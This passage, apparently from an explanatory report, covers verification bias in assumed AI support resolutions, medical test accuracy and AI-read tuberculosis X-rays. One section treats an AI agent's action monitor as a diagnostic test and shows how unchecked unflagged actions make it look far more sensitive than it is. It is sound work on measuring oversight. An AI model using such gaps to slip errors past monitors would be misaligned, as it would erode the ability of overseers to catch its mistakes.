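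In a second thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (2025), bosbeest reported checking four weeks of conversations. Fin had taken part in 40, and Intercom had marked 16 of them as resolved, a rate of 40%. By bosbeest's count, Fin had not solved 9 of the 16. That leaves 7 solved out of 40, or 17.5%, although bosbeest gave the figure as 12.5%.

Wright (2026), in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved*, found the same problem with more complex or personal questions and tried to have Fin pass inactive conversations to staff. Fin then stopped answering even basic questions and sent everything to staff.

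At least one other business sees little of this. A participant in the discussion that evidueMaker started, who handles about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited Fin's resolutions several times. The audits typically found only a handful of customers who were still struggling, and in most of those cases Fin had given a good answer that the customer ignored or disliked. This participant sometimes blamed the customer where bosbeest would blame the agent, so the two counts may not use the same standard. The counts also come from different products and from people who chose to post, so they can't establish how often assumed resolutions are wrong.

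### Repeat contact as a late label

A customer's return soon after a resolution is new evidence about that resolution. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, Osmundsen (May 2026) asked Intercom to count customers who open a new conversation within a chosen time after Fin resolves one. He argued that a high resolution rate means much more when few customers return. Intercom marked the request as released in June.

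The released measure differs from the request. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* defines the recontact rate as the share of all new conversations whose customer had another conversation resolved in the previous 24 hours, with versions for 48 and 72 hours. Suppose a business has 1,000 conversations, Fin resolves 250 of them, and 50 of those resolutions lead the customer to open a new conversation within a day. Customers came back after 20% of Fin's resolutions, but those returns add only 5 percentage points to the recontact rate. The definition also doesn't require that Fin resolved the earlier conversation or that the new one concerns the same problem.

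Customers who return through a separate phone or email system are harder to count. One participant in evidueMaker's discussion recommended exporting the records from each system, matching them by customer, and looking for repeat contacts within 72 hours and within seven days. Someone would then read a sample to separate old problems from new ones.

That reading matters because customers sometimes return for unrelated reasons, and many who got a wrong answer never return. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 assumed resolutions are wrong and half of those customers come back. Another 80 customers whose problem Fin did solve return with a different question. The return rate is 18%, which is close to the true error rate of 20% only by coincidence. Removing the 80 unrelated returns would leave an estimate of 10%, half the true rate.

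No independent study appears to have checked Fin's assumed resolutions against what happened to the customers. The nearest evidence comes from companies' experiments with other agents. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-day test in which their company, T-Tech, randomly assigned customers with questions about its referral program to an older scripted bot or a new AI agent.

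| | Older bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Reviewed interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

With the new agent, only 55% of the repeat contact recorded within five days came in the first 24 hours. The new agent's measured advantage also depended on the window, falling from 5.2 points at 48 hours to 2.9 points at five days.

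The error rates in the last row come from a random audit. Trained assessors reviewed interactions without knowing which system produced them, and an error counted if at least three of five assessors chose the same category. The new agent's error rate is far below its repeat-contact rates. Customers may return for reasons unrelated to a mistake, and the assessors judged the agent's conduct in the conversation, not whether the customer's problem eventually went away. T-Tech's audit is good evidence about the quality of the advice, but it doesn't show how many closed cases were actually resolved.

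Customers also return often after talking to people. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 680,676 support chats from August 2024 on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, most of which human workers handled. In 43% of all chats, the customer contacted support again about the same issue within seven days. Only 17% of chats received a rating.

Alibaba randomly assigned some workers to supervise an AI agent on standard requests, while others handled such requests themselves. The agent had no detectable effect on repeat contact, but customers' average rating fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. In the 3,874 chats that the agent finished without human intervention, repeat contact was about the same as in similar chats that people handled, but ratings were 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues think ratings fell because customers disliked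 how the agent communicated, not because it solved fewer problems. The comparison for these 3,874 chats may make the agent look better than it is, though, because it excludes chats in which the monitoring software or the supervisor triggered an intervention.

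## Medical tests: when only some patients get the confirming test

A company can ask a customer whether its agent solved their problem, but a patient usually can't say whether a scan missed a tumour, so a doctor has to compare the scan with a more reliable test, called the reference standard. This might be a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for a laboratory to examine, or an angiogram, an X-ray of blood vessels after an injection of dye. These tests are expensive and carry some risk, so doctors mostly order them for patients whose first test was positive. Most patients with a negative result don't get the reference test, including some whose disease the first test missed.

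If researchers then judge the first test using only the patients who had both tests, they get its accuracy wrong. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) credits Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) with the name "work-up bias" for this error, and Begg and Greenes (1983) with "verification bias". According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Reid, Lachs and Feinstein found the error in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another review found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

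### Four measures of a test

Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, define four measures for a test with a yes-or-no result:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the disease who test positive |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the disease who test negative |
| Positive predictive value | Share of patients with a positive test who have the disease |
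| Negative predictive value | Share of patients with a negative test who don't have the disease |

Researchers calculate sensitivity as a share of the patients who are ill, and specificity as a share of those who are well. They calculate the predictive values as shares of the patients who tested positive or negative, and they know those test results even for patients who never got the confirming test.

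Suppose 1,000 patients take a test, and doctors check most of the positives but few of the negatives:

| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 800 |
| Checked, has the disease | 90 | 2 |
| Checked, doesn't have the disease | 90 | 38 |
| Never checked | 20 | 760 |

Among the checked patients, 92 have the disease and 90 of those tested positive, so the sensitivity appears to be 98%. The other 128 don't have the disease and 38 of those tested negative, so the specificity appears to be 30%. Both figures are misleading because they leave out the 760 patients who tested negative and weren't checked. That group includes nearly all the patients whose disease the test missed and nearly all those it correctly cleared. Leaving out the missed cases makes the sensitivity too high, and leaving out the correctly cleared patients makes the specificity too low.

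Kohn and colleagues give an extreme example, a study of whether pain in the lower right abdomen indicates appendicitis in children. The study included only children who had their appendix removed, 1,366 in all. Surgeons rarely operate on a child without this pain, so the study mostly measured how surgeons choose their patients. The pain was present in 96% of the children with appendicitis and 95% of those without it, which gave the sign a sensitivity of 96%, a specificity of 5% and apparently no diagnostic value.

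### Patients never checked, and patients checked another way

A study has partial verification when some patients never get the reference standard. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give several reasons why this happens. When a PET scan shows bright spots where cancer may have spread, a doctor can biopsy them, but a clear scan shows no spot to biopsy. Angiography can cause serious complications, so doctors now consider it unethical to use it to check low-risk patients for a blood clot in the lungs. Sometimes the reason is unknown, as in one prostate study where 145 of 1,000 men qualified for a biopsy but 54 of those 145 didn't have one.

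Researchers often use an easier check for patients who don't get the confirming test, such as calling them later to ask how they are. This is differential verification, in which different patients get different reference standards. Every patient then has a recorded outcome, but the two standards may disagree about the same patient.

Mild appendicitis, which sometimes clears up without treatment, shows how this can make a test look more accurate than it is. If a child with a mild case has the typical pain, a surgeon operates and finds an inflamed appendix, so the sign counts as correct. If the child has no pain, the doctors wait, the inflammation goes away, and the researchers record that the child never had appendicitis, so the sign counts as correct again. Kohn and colleagues conclude that differential verification makes both sensitivity and specificity too high when a disease can resolve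 by itself, and too low when a disease becomes detectable only during follow-up.

A study of elbow injuries allows a rough estimate of the effect. Patients who couldn't fully straighten the injured arm tested positive. According to Kohn and colleagues, all 647 adults who tested positive had an X-ray. Of the 311 who tested negative, 58 had an X-ray, which found two fractures. The other 253 had only a follow-up, which found three problems. Counting all five as fractures gives a negative predictive value of 98.4%. But if fractures were as common in the follow-up group as among the 58 who had X-rays, X-raying everyone would have found about six more, and the value would be 96.5%.

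The difference matters because the test was meant to spare people an X-ray. De Groot and colleagues used data from 181 people in the same study who tested negative but were X-rayed anyway, and also found that the corrected value fell below the desired 97%. But those X-rays departed from the study's protocol. If the doctors ordered them because they suspected a fracture, the correction overstates how many fractures the test missed.

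It isn't always obvious which standard is better. De Groot and colleagues point out that a microscope can find a few inflamed cells in an appendix, but a doctor may care more about whether the patient would have recovered without surgery. They recommend reporting a test's accuracy separately for each standard.

### The Begg-Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes's 1983 method corrects for partial verification, and according to *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) it was the first to do so. It starts with Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of disease given a test result into the probability of a test result given disease. Write D for having the disease, and T+ and T− for a positive and a negative test. Then:

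sensitivity = P(T+ | D) = P(D | T+) × P(T+) / [P(D | T+) × P(T+) + P(D | T−) × P(T−)]

The numerator is the share of all patients who have the disease and test positive. The denominator adds the share who have the disease and test negative, so it is the share of all patients who have the disease.

Everyone took the test, so P(T+) and P(T−) can be calculated directly from the data, and in the example they are 20% and 80%. The probabilities of disease are harder to estimate, because researchers know who has the disease only among checked patients. Begg and Greenes assumed that checked and unchecked patients with the same test result are equally likely to have the disease. In the terms introduced earlier, they assumed that outcomes are missing at random given the test result.

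Under that assumption, the rest is arithmetic. Half of the 180 checked positives have the disease, so about 100 of all 200 positives do. Of the 40 checked negatives, 5% have it, so about 40 of all 800 negatives do. This gives an estimate of the table that doctors would have obtained by checking everyone:

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 100 | 40 | 140 |
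| Doesn't have the disease | 100 | 760 | 860 |

The corrected sensitivity is 100 / 140, or 71%, and the corrected specificity is 760 / 860, or 88%. By these figures, the test misses more than a quarter of cases and is fairly good at identifying healthy people, whereas the uncorrected figures suggested that it almost never missed the disease but constantly raised false alarms.

The weighting method that Corbin and colleagues used gives the same answer here. Doctors checked one in 20 negatives, so each checked negative counts as 20 patients. They checked 180 of the 200 positives, so each checked positive counts as 200 / 180, or about 1.1 patients.

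The predictive values need no correction. The positive predictive value is 50% among both the checked patients (90 / 180) and all patients in the completed table (100 / 200). The negative predictive value is 95% in both. Doctors checked positives far more often than negatives, but each predictive value uses only one of those groups, so the difference in checking rates doesn't affect it. The share of patients with the disease combines both groups, so it changes from 42% among the checked patients to 14% in the completed table.

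This works only if the test result alone determines who gets checked, apart from chance. If doctors also consider symptoms or medical history, the patients they check in each group are no longer typical of that group, and the predictive values can be wrong too.

### When doctors have another reason to check

Doctors usually order an invasive test after a negative result only when they have some other reason to. In one study that Alonzo describes, 487 patients with chest pain had stress echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart under stress. Of these, 50 of the 80 patients with a positive scan and 28 of the 407 with a negative one then had angiograms, which showed coronary artery disease in 43 of the 50 and 15 of the 28. Correcting for the patients who had no angiogram lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24%.

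More than half of the 28 checked negatives had the disease. The correction applies that share to all 407 negatives, which implies that the scan missed about 218 people with the disease. But doctors probably chose those 28 patients because something else worried them. If so, the scan detects more than 24% of cases, though the table alone can't show how much more.

The breast-cytology study by El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, includes evidence about the patients whom the reference standard missed. In this procedure a doctor draws cells from a breast lump with a fine needle and a specialist looks for cancer. The reference standard is histology, the examination of a piece of tissue. The data cover 1,820 tumours at a French cancer centre. Leaving out unclear results and samples with too few cells, the outcomes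 were:

| | Positive cytology | Negative cytology |
|---|---|---|
| Histology found cancer | 803 | 24 |
| Histology found no cancer | 1 | 115 |
| Follow-up found cancer | 12 | 1 |
| Follow-up found no cancer | 0 | 471 |
| Lost to follow-up | 26 | 160 |

If histology and follow-up count equally, the sensitivity is 97%. El Chamieh and colleagues then treated histology as the only valid check and applied the Begg-Greenes correction. Of the 139 tumours with negative cytology that had histology, 24 (17%) were cancer. Applying that share to the 632 negatives without histology adds 109 missed cancers and lowers the sensitivity to 86%.

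But doctors followed up 472 of those 632 tumours with imaging over 18 months. If 17% had been cancers, there would have been about 82, but the follow-up found one. Imaging would have to miss nearly every cancer to explain this, and El Chamieh and colleagues assumed elsewhere in their analysis that it detects about 85%. A better explanation is that doctors sent a tumour for histology when a physical examination or a scan looked worrying, even if the cytology was negative. If so, the corrected sensitivity of 86% is probably too low. If cancer was as rare among all 632 tumours as the follow-up suggests, the sensitivity would still be about 97%.

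The researchers also tried multiple imputation, which fills in each missing outcome several times using the patient's other data and combines the results. They used age, tumour size and scan grade as well as the cytology, and still got 87%. They didn't have access to the clinical findings, so whatever made the doctors choose these tumours may not have been in the data.

Trying several correction methods offers little protection against this. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, compared six methods on two older sets of patients. For a liver scan, the uncorrected sensitivity was 89.5%, and all six methods gave between 83.4% and 83.8%. For a breast examination using light, where only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy, the methods lowered sensitivity from 78.8% to between 27.9% and 29.2%. The methods agree because they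 all assume that outcomes are missing at random. If doctors decided who got the confirming test for reasons not recorded in the data, all six would be wrong.

An extension by Zhou (1993), which Alonzo describes, replaces the assumption with the labelling ratio among patients with the same test result, which the researcher must supply but seldom knows. In the example with 1,000 patients, suppose doctors were three times as likely to check a negative patient who had the disease as one who did not. The observed odds of disease among checked negatives, 2 to 38, would then be three times too high. Only about 14 of the 800 negatives would have the disease, instead of 40, and the sensitivity would be 88% instead of 71%.

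A researcher who assumes nothing about the unchecked patients can only give a range for the test's sensitivity. In the heart study, that range is 10% to 83%. Sensitivity is lowest if every unchecked patient who tested negative has the disease and none who tested positive does, and highest if the reverse is true. Even so, Alonzo shows that the uncorrected figures, a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 65%, cannot both be right, however the missing outcomes are filled in.

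### A few missed cases decide the answer

Even if doctors choose the negatives to check completely at random, the corrected sensitivity can be unreliable. In the example, it depends on just two patients who had a negative test and turned out to have the disease. Each stands for 20 patients, so one more or one fewer changes the result substantially:

| Checked negatives with the disease | Estimate for all 800 negatives | Corrected sensitivity |
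|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 of 40 | 20 | 83% |
| 2 of 40 | 40 | 71% |
| 3 of 40 | 60 | 63% |

Chance alone could easily produce any of these rows. If 40 of the 800 negatives have the disease, a random sample of 40 negatives will include none of them about one time in eight, and the corrected sensitivity will then be 100%. If 2 of the 40 sampled negatives have the disease, the 95% confidence interval for the disease rate among negatives is about 0.6% to 17%, which corresponds to a sensitivity from 95% down to 43%.

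Cronin and Vickers (2008) simulated this problem in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. They created 5,000 artificial patients, 10% of whom had the disease, and gave each a test score that tended to be higher in those who had it. They measured the test by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than one without it. The test's true AUC was 0.75, and 0.5 would be no better than guessing. They then hid most of the patients' outcomes, letting only the score affect which patients kept theirs, so the correction's assumption held exactly.

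In five trial runs with about 10% of patients checked, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852, or from nearly useless to very good. Cronin and Vickers then ran 2,000 simulations for each of several checking patterns:

| Patients checked | Who was checked | Range of the middle 95% of corrected AUCs |
|---|---|---|
| All | Everyone | 0.728–0.774 |
| 60% | Mostly high scores, some low | 0.713–0.786 |
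| 10% | Mostly high scores | 0.577–0.860 |
| 10% | All scores, fairly evenly | 0.677–0.820 |
| 60% | Almost nobody with a low score | 0.552–0.819 |

The average corrected AUC was close to the truth in most of these patterns, but single results varied widely around it. When 10% of patients were checked, mostly those with high scores, a study of 5,000 people was about as precise as a study of 100 people with complete checks. The last two rows show that who gets checked matters more than how many do. Checking 10% of patients fairly evenly gave better estimates than checking 60% and skipping those with low scores, because the cases a test misses can be found only by checking patients with low scores.

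When doctors checked 10% of patients, mostly those with high scores, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time, rather than 95%. Cronin and Vickers calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, which measures how much the result varies across new samples drawn from the existing data. If the existing data contain no missed cases, the new samples won't contain any either.

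Published studies had the same weakness. One reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test based on self-collected swabs. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the confirming examination, and none of those with a negative swab had the disease. Cronin and Vickers calculated that one missed case among them would have lowered the figure to 70%. A heart-scan study with 14,273 patients found 32 missed cases. If it had found 40, its corrected sensitivity would have fallen only from 65% to 62%.

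The problem persists in recent work. In *An effective screening tool for uncovering degenerative cervical myelopathy*, Nouri, Bouhalassa and colleagues (2026) tested a checklist for detecting compression of the spinal cord in the neck. Of 200 patients with other spinal problems, 69 scored high enough to count as positive. Of these, 57 had an MRI scan, and the scan led to a diagnosis in 29. Of the 131 who scored negative, 26 had a scan for some other reason, and one had the condition. The checklist's sensitivity was 96.7% among scanned patients and 87.4% after correcting for those who weren't scanned, with a bootstrapped interval of 67% to 100% for the corrected figure.

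Nouri and colleagues acknowledge that the correction depends on one patient and call it exploratory, and their abstract gives only the 96.7%. They regard 87.4% as a conservative lower bound because the test-negative patients who were scanned were probably more symptomatic than the rest. This reasonably addresses how doctors chose which patients to scan, but not the chance error in a rate based on 26 patients. An exact confidence interval for 1 in 26 extends to nearly 20%, and at that rate the sensitivity would be about 58%.

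*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) discusses a prostate cancer study that gave 403 men three screening tests and offered a biopsy to anyone with at least one positive result. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted something on his scan. The Begg-Greenes method applies his result to the other 220, so if his biopsy had found cancer, the method would have added 220 estimated cancers. The corrected sensitivities were similar to the uncorrected ones, which implies that his biopsy was clear.

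Day and colleagues recommend giving the reference standard to a random share of the patients with negative results. This makes the correction's assumption true by design, but the sample must also be large enough to include a reasonable number of missed cases. In the example, checking 200 of the 800 negatives instead of 40 would find about ten missed cases and narrow the range for the sensitivity from 43–95% to about 58–84%. In medicine, however, this means that many healthy people undergo an unpleasant and sometimes risky procedure.

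### A monitor that flags an agent's errors

Some companies run a monitor, a program that reads an agent's actions and flags the ones that look wrong. A flag is like a positive test, a real error is like the disease, and a careful human review is like the reference standard. Staff review most flagged actions and few of the others.

The table of 1,000 patients can also describe 1,000 agent actions. The monitor flags 200 actions, and staff review 180 of those and find 90 errors. They also review 40 of the 800 unflagged actions and find two errors. If the company uses only the reviewed actions, it will estimate that the monitor catches 98% of errors. The corrected estimate is 71%, with about 40 errors among the unflagged actions. The company can trust its figure for false alarms, since half of the flags are real errors in both calculations.

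Reviewed actions also overstate the agent's own error rate, which is 42% among them but an estimated 14% overall. About 66% of errors get a label, compared with 15% of successes, a labelling ratio of 4.4. This happens even though reviewers choose actions based only on the flag, without knowing which ones are errors.

This version of the problem already occurs in medical software. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* concerns programs that search patient records for people with a given condition. Testing such a program on a sample with extra positives gives misleading accuracy figures unless researchers adjust for how they chose the sample. The problem also occurs with programs that read chest X-rays when nobody checks the images the programs mark as normal.

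The correction fails badly if the company learns about unflagged actions only from complaints. Suppose staff review no unflagged actions but receive ten justified complaints about them. Every labelled unflagged action is then an error, so the Begg-Greenes method would treat all 800 unflagged actions as errors and estimate the monitor's sensitivity at 11%. Labels from complaints are missing not at random, which breaks the method's assumption.

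Counting unflagged actions as successes unless a customer complains creates differential verification instead, because reviewers still judge the flagged actions. If reviewers checked every flagged action and found 100 errors, and customers complained about four of the 40 errors that the monitor missed, the measured sensitivity would be 100 / 104, or 96%. Relying on complaints is a weaker check than the one in the elbow study, where someone contacted the patients.

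Reviewers who know what the monitor decided can also distort the estimate of its accuracy. Kohn and colleagues warn that when experts see a test's result before making their own diagnosis, the test tends to look more sensitive and more specific. A company can avoid this by mixing flagged and unflagged actions and hiding the flags from the reviewers. It can also pick the unflagged actions at random, which is easier to justify than a random biopsy because reading a log entry doesn't hurt anyone.

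## AI-read chest X-rays for tuberculosis: negative results that nobody checks

Tuberculosis programmes already run a monitor of this kind. Software scores each chest X-ray, and health workers ask people who score above a threshold, or who have symptoms, to cough up sputum for a laboratory test. Since 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over. According to *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence. Screening this way saves expensive tests, but the software's score also helps determine who gets tested, and therefore whose tuberculosis is found.

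### Who gives sputum

*Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography* (Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues, 2021) describes Vukuzazi, a health survey in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. Residents came to mobile camps, answered questions about symptoms (cough, fever, night sweats and weight loss) and had an X-ray. A program, CAD4TB, scored the X-ray from 0 to 100. Anyone with a symptom or a high enough score gave sputum. A radiologist later read every X-ray without seeing the scores, and the team visited people at home if the radiologist saw an abnormality that had been missed at the camp.

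The team began with a threshold of 60. Among the first 1,090 participants, the radiologist found 198 with abnormal lungs, and only 54 of them had met that threshold. Camp staff had sent 131 of the 198 home without taking sputum, and the team never reached 22 of those. The team then lowered the threshold to 25.

The survey found tuberculosis in 99 of 9,914 people. Only 20 of the 99 reported any symptom, and the radiologist had judged 19 of the 99 people's X-rays normal. One of those 19 people was a 31-year-old with no symptoms and a score of 39. Under the original threshold, this person would have gone home, nobody would have visited, and the survey would have had no evidence that they had the disease.

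A software update can have the same effect as a new threshold. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of two versions of another product, Lunit INSIGHT, in which the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. Keeping the old threshold would have cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. The share of people without tuberculosis who had to give sputum, and so got a label, would have risen from 54% to 77%.

### Five ways to treat the untested

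Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases*, reanalysed data from 9,869 Vukuzazi participants. Of these, 6,369 were eligible for a sputum test and 4,942 had one. The other 1,427 had no result because, for example, they couldn't produce sputum or were out when the team called. None of the 3,500 ineligible participants had a test. The Begg-Greenes correction can't be used for the ineligible group because it scales up from a group's tested members, and this group has none.

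In the laboratory, Xpert Ultra, which detects the bacterium's DNA, was positive for 41 people, and culture, which grows the bacterium, was positive for 51. Keter and colleagues estimated prevalence (the share of people with the disease) in two ways. One method counted a person as ill if either test was positive, and the other, latent class analysis, allowed for mistakes in both tests.

| Treatment of people without a sputum result | Either test positive | Latent class analysis |
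|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Count them as negative | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Fill in their results by multiple imputation | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Fill them in within the model, assuming missing at random | – | 0.9% |
| Fill them in within the model, assuming missing not at random | – | 0.7% |

Leaving out people who weren't tested roughly doubles the estimate, because those who gave sputum had symptoms or suspicious X-rays. The estimates from the other methods differ less, and their margins of error overlap.

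### How latent class analysis works without a correct answer

A latent class model estimates the accuracy of each test without treating any of them as the truth. It assumes that each person belongs to one of two hidden classes, ill or well, and that each test has one probability of being positive among the ill and another among the well. Here the "tests" include symptoms, the radiologist's reading, the software's score and the two laboratory tests. The estimates are the probabilities that best explain how often each combination of results occurs.

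Comparing the results of two tests can be used to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose that the tests never give a false alarm and that they miss cases independently of each other. Both are positive for 39 people, only the first for another 21, and only the second for another 26. The first test caught 39 of the 65 cases the second found, so its sensitivity is 60%. It found 60 cases in all, which means there are 100 cases in total. At least one test found 86 of them, so both missed 14.

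The calculation goes wrong if the tests tend to miss the same people. Someone with few bacteria in their sputum may well test negative on both Xpert and culture. The two tests then agree more often than independent tests would, so each looks more sensitive than it is and the number of hidden cases is underestimated. Keter and colleagues therefore allowed for correlation between results from the same X-ray or the same sputum. They also used starting assumptions, partly from earlier studies, about how common tuberculosis was and how rarely the laboratory tests gave false positives. In the version of the model that assumed results were missing not at random, they estimated sensitivity at 62% for Xpert Ultra and 66% for culture, give or take 15 to 20 percentage points.

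That version also assumed that tuberculosis was no more common among untested people than among tested people, and that the laboratory tests would have been no more sensitive in the untested group. For eligible people with no result, it gave a prevalence of 0.7%, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the model) of 0.4% to 1.3%. The missing-at-random version gave 1.7%, with an interval of 0.3% to 7.2%. Both versions used the same data, so the narrower interval reflects stronger assumptions.

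### Why counting the untested as healthy can work

Nobody knows the true prevalence in Vukuzazi, so Keter and colleagues tried the methods on 100 artificial populations of 10,000 people. In these, 2.0% of people had tuberculosis: 3.3% of those tested, 2.7% of those eligible but untested, and 0.1% of the ineligible. Leaving out the untested gave an estimate of 4.1% if a positive result on either test counted as proof, and 3.4% with the latent class model. Filling in results within the model gave 1.7% under both assumptions. Counting the untested as negative gave 2.0%, matching the true prevalence.

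This is surprising, because 44 of the roughly 200 cases were among the untested, and the method counted all 44 as healthy. False positives seem to have made up the difference. About 156 of the tested people had tuberculosis, but an estimate of 2.0% means that about 200 tested positive. In the simulation, each laboratory test was wrongly positive for 0.7% of healthy people, which is enough to produce that surplus. Keter and colleagues acknowledge that the method should, in theory, give too low an estimate.

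In further simulations, the underestimate became apparent once the true prevalence reached 3%, but that threshold is specific to this set-up. If a fifth of cases go untested, the method misses that fifth whether the disease is rare or common. At a prevalence of 1%, the missed cases amount to only 0.2 percentage points, which a survey of this size can hardly detect. At 10%, they amount to 2 points. The number of false alarms stays about the same as the disease becomes more common, so they offset a smaller share of the missed cases.

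The more important condition is that the screening sends most of the ill people for a test. Counting untested people as negative is like counting an AI's response as a success when the user doesn't react to it. In the simulation, 78% of people with tuberculosis were tested. In the WildChat conversations, users reacted to at most 21% of failures, so the same convention caused far more error there.

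Counting untested people as negative can get the prevalence right, but it doesn't correct the software's sensitivity, because it adds nobody to the known cases from which sensitivity is calculated. It therefore gives a programme little help in estimating how many sick people its software misses. In Vukuzazi, the latent class model put the sensitivity of a newer version of CAD4TB at 97% both when it left out the untested and when it counted them as negative. The estimate fell to 89% when the model filled in their results as missing not at random. Counting the untested as negative did raise the specificity estimate from 55% to 65%, and the more elaborate methods also gave 65%.

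Keter and colleagues estimate that the survey could have missed up to 15.3% of cases because its design did not test ineligible participants. They divided the prevalence among ineligible participants by the overall prevalence. But only about 35% of participants were ineligible, so the same figures imply that about 5% of cases were in that group.

### One survey in Lesotho, several verdicts on the software

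Chen and colleagues warn that how researchers count untested people can change how well the software appears to work. In their example, Lesotho's 2019 national survey, estimated prevalence ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%. The lowest estimate divides the 142 confirmed cases by the 17,070 people in the analysis, and the highest divides them by the 5,214 whose sputum gave a clear result. The original analysis of the survey is *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues, 2024).

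In this survey the software didn't choose who gave sputum. Clinicians read the X-rays on the spot, with instructions to call doubtful ones abnormal, and anyone with an abnormal X-ray or a symptom was eligible. Vanobberghen and colleagues then ran CAD4TB on the stored images to find a threshold for a planned trial. They wanted to meet the WHO's minimum targets, a sensitivity of over 90% and preferably a specificity of over 70%. At a threshold of 13, the results were:

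| Treatment of people without a result | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 2.7% | 90.1% | 55.4% |
| Count them as negative | 0.83% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| Count the ineligible as negative, impute the rest | 0.89% | 89.7% | 74.2% |
| Impute everyone | 1.1% | 79.2% | 74.3% |
| Latent class analysis | 1.2% | 83.2% | 74.9% |

The software falls far short of the specificity target in the first row and meets both targets in the second. If the fourth row is right, the trial would need a threshold of about 3 to reach 90% sensitivity. Specificity would then be 38%, so 62% of healthy people would have to give sputum instead of 26%.

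Vanobberghen and colleagues chose 13. They argue that imputing everyone creates too many cases, because it assumes that ineligible people resemble tested people with similar recorded characteristics. Their best estimate of the prevalence, 0.97%, assumes that eligible people without a result were ill as often as those with one, and adds about five cases among the ineligible. This seems reasonable, since clinicians had already looked at the ineligible people's X-rays and tended to err towards calling them abnormal. Imputing everyone also looks unstable, since it added 41 cases on average but anywhere from 15 to 222 in a single run.

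For unknown reasons, 128 ineligible people in the survey had a sputum test anyway, and none had tuberculosis. Vanobberghen and colleagues left these results out of the analysis. The results are consistent with nearly all ineligible people being healthy, but also with a prevalence of around 2%, which would mean more than 220 undetected cases among the 11,177 ineligible people.

A later analysis of the same survey was less favourable. In *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025) left out 33,284 people because they had no laboratory result, and added 1,220 patients from a study in which everyone had symptoms. At 90% sensitivity, the same version of CAD4TB had a specificity of 65%, below the target. Nzimande and colleagues say this is probably because their data aren't typical of screening. The people they left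 out are mostly those whose X-rays are easiest to clear, so leaving them out makes the software look worse at recognising healthy lungs.

### Missed cases in the Philippines

The gap matters most when a programme uses its own results to choose a threshold. *Performance of chest X-ray with computer-aided detection* (Marquez, Carpio and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a case-finding project in the Philippines. Chen and colleagues report that, in that project, raising the threshold of the qXR software from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the share of laboratory tests avoided from 24.9% to 41.9% and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%.

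Chen and colleagues call these "pseudo-estimates" because most people with a negative software result never had a laboratory test. A missed case can enter the calculation only if somebody tested that person for another reason. Suppose the project found 1,000 cases, 44 of them below 0.5 and 56 between the two thresholds. If it had tested everyone above 0.5 but only a representative fifth of the people below, there would really be 220 cases below 0.5. The software would then miss 19% of cases at the lower threshold and 23% at the higher one. Raising the threshold would still increase the share of cases missed by about five percentage points, but the software would miss many more people at either setting than the known cases suggest.

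### When the sputum test misses the disease

People who give sputum at least get a label. Macpherson, Kik and colleagues (2024) tested how good that label is in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*. They followed 483 adults in Khayelitsha, South Africa, who lived with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis, and asked all of them for sputum, regardless of their symptoms or X-ray results.

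The routine check is a single Xpert test on sputum that the person coughs up unaided. Only 60% of participants could produce any, so the researchers also had participants breathe in a salt-water mist, which loosens mucus, and collected two or three more samples to test with both Xpert and culture. With this help, 96% produced sputum. The full set of tests found 23 people with tuberculosis, including 7 whom the routine check had found.

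With only 23 cases, the true share of cases that the routine check finds could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 53%. Household contacts may also have earlier or milder disease than people who come to a clinic, and the study used an older version of Xpert than Vukuzazi did. Even so, a programme that relied on the routine check would have recorded the 16 people it missed as healthy and counted any software flags on them as false alarms.

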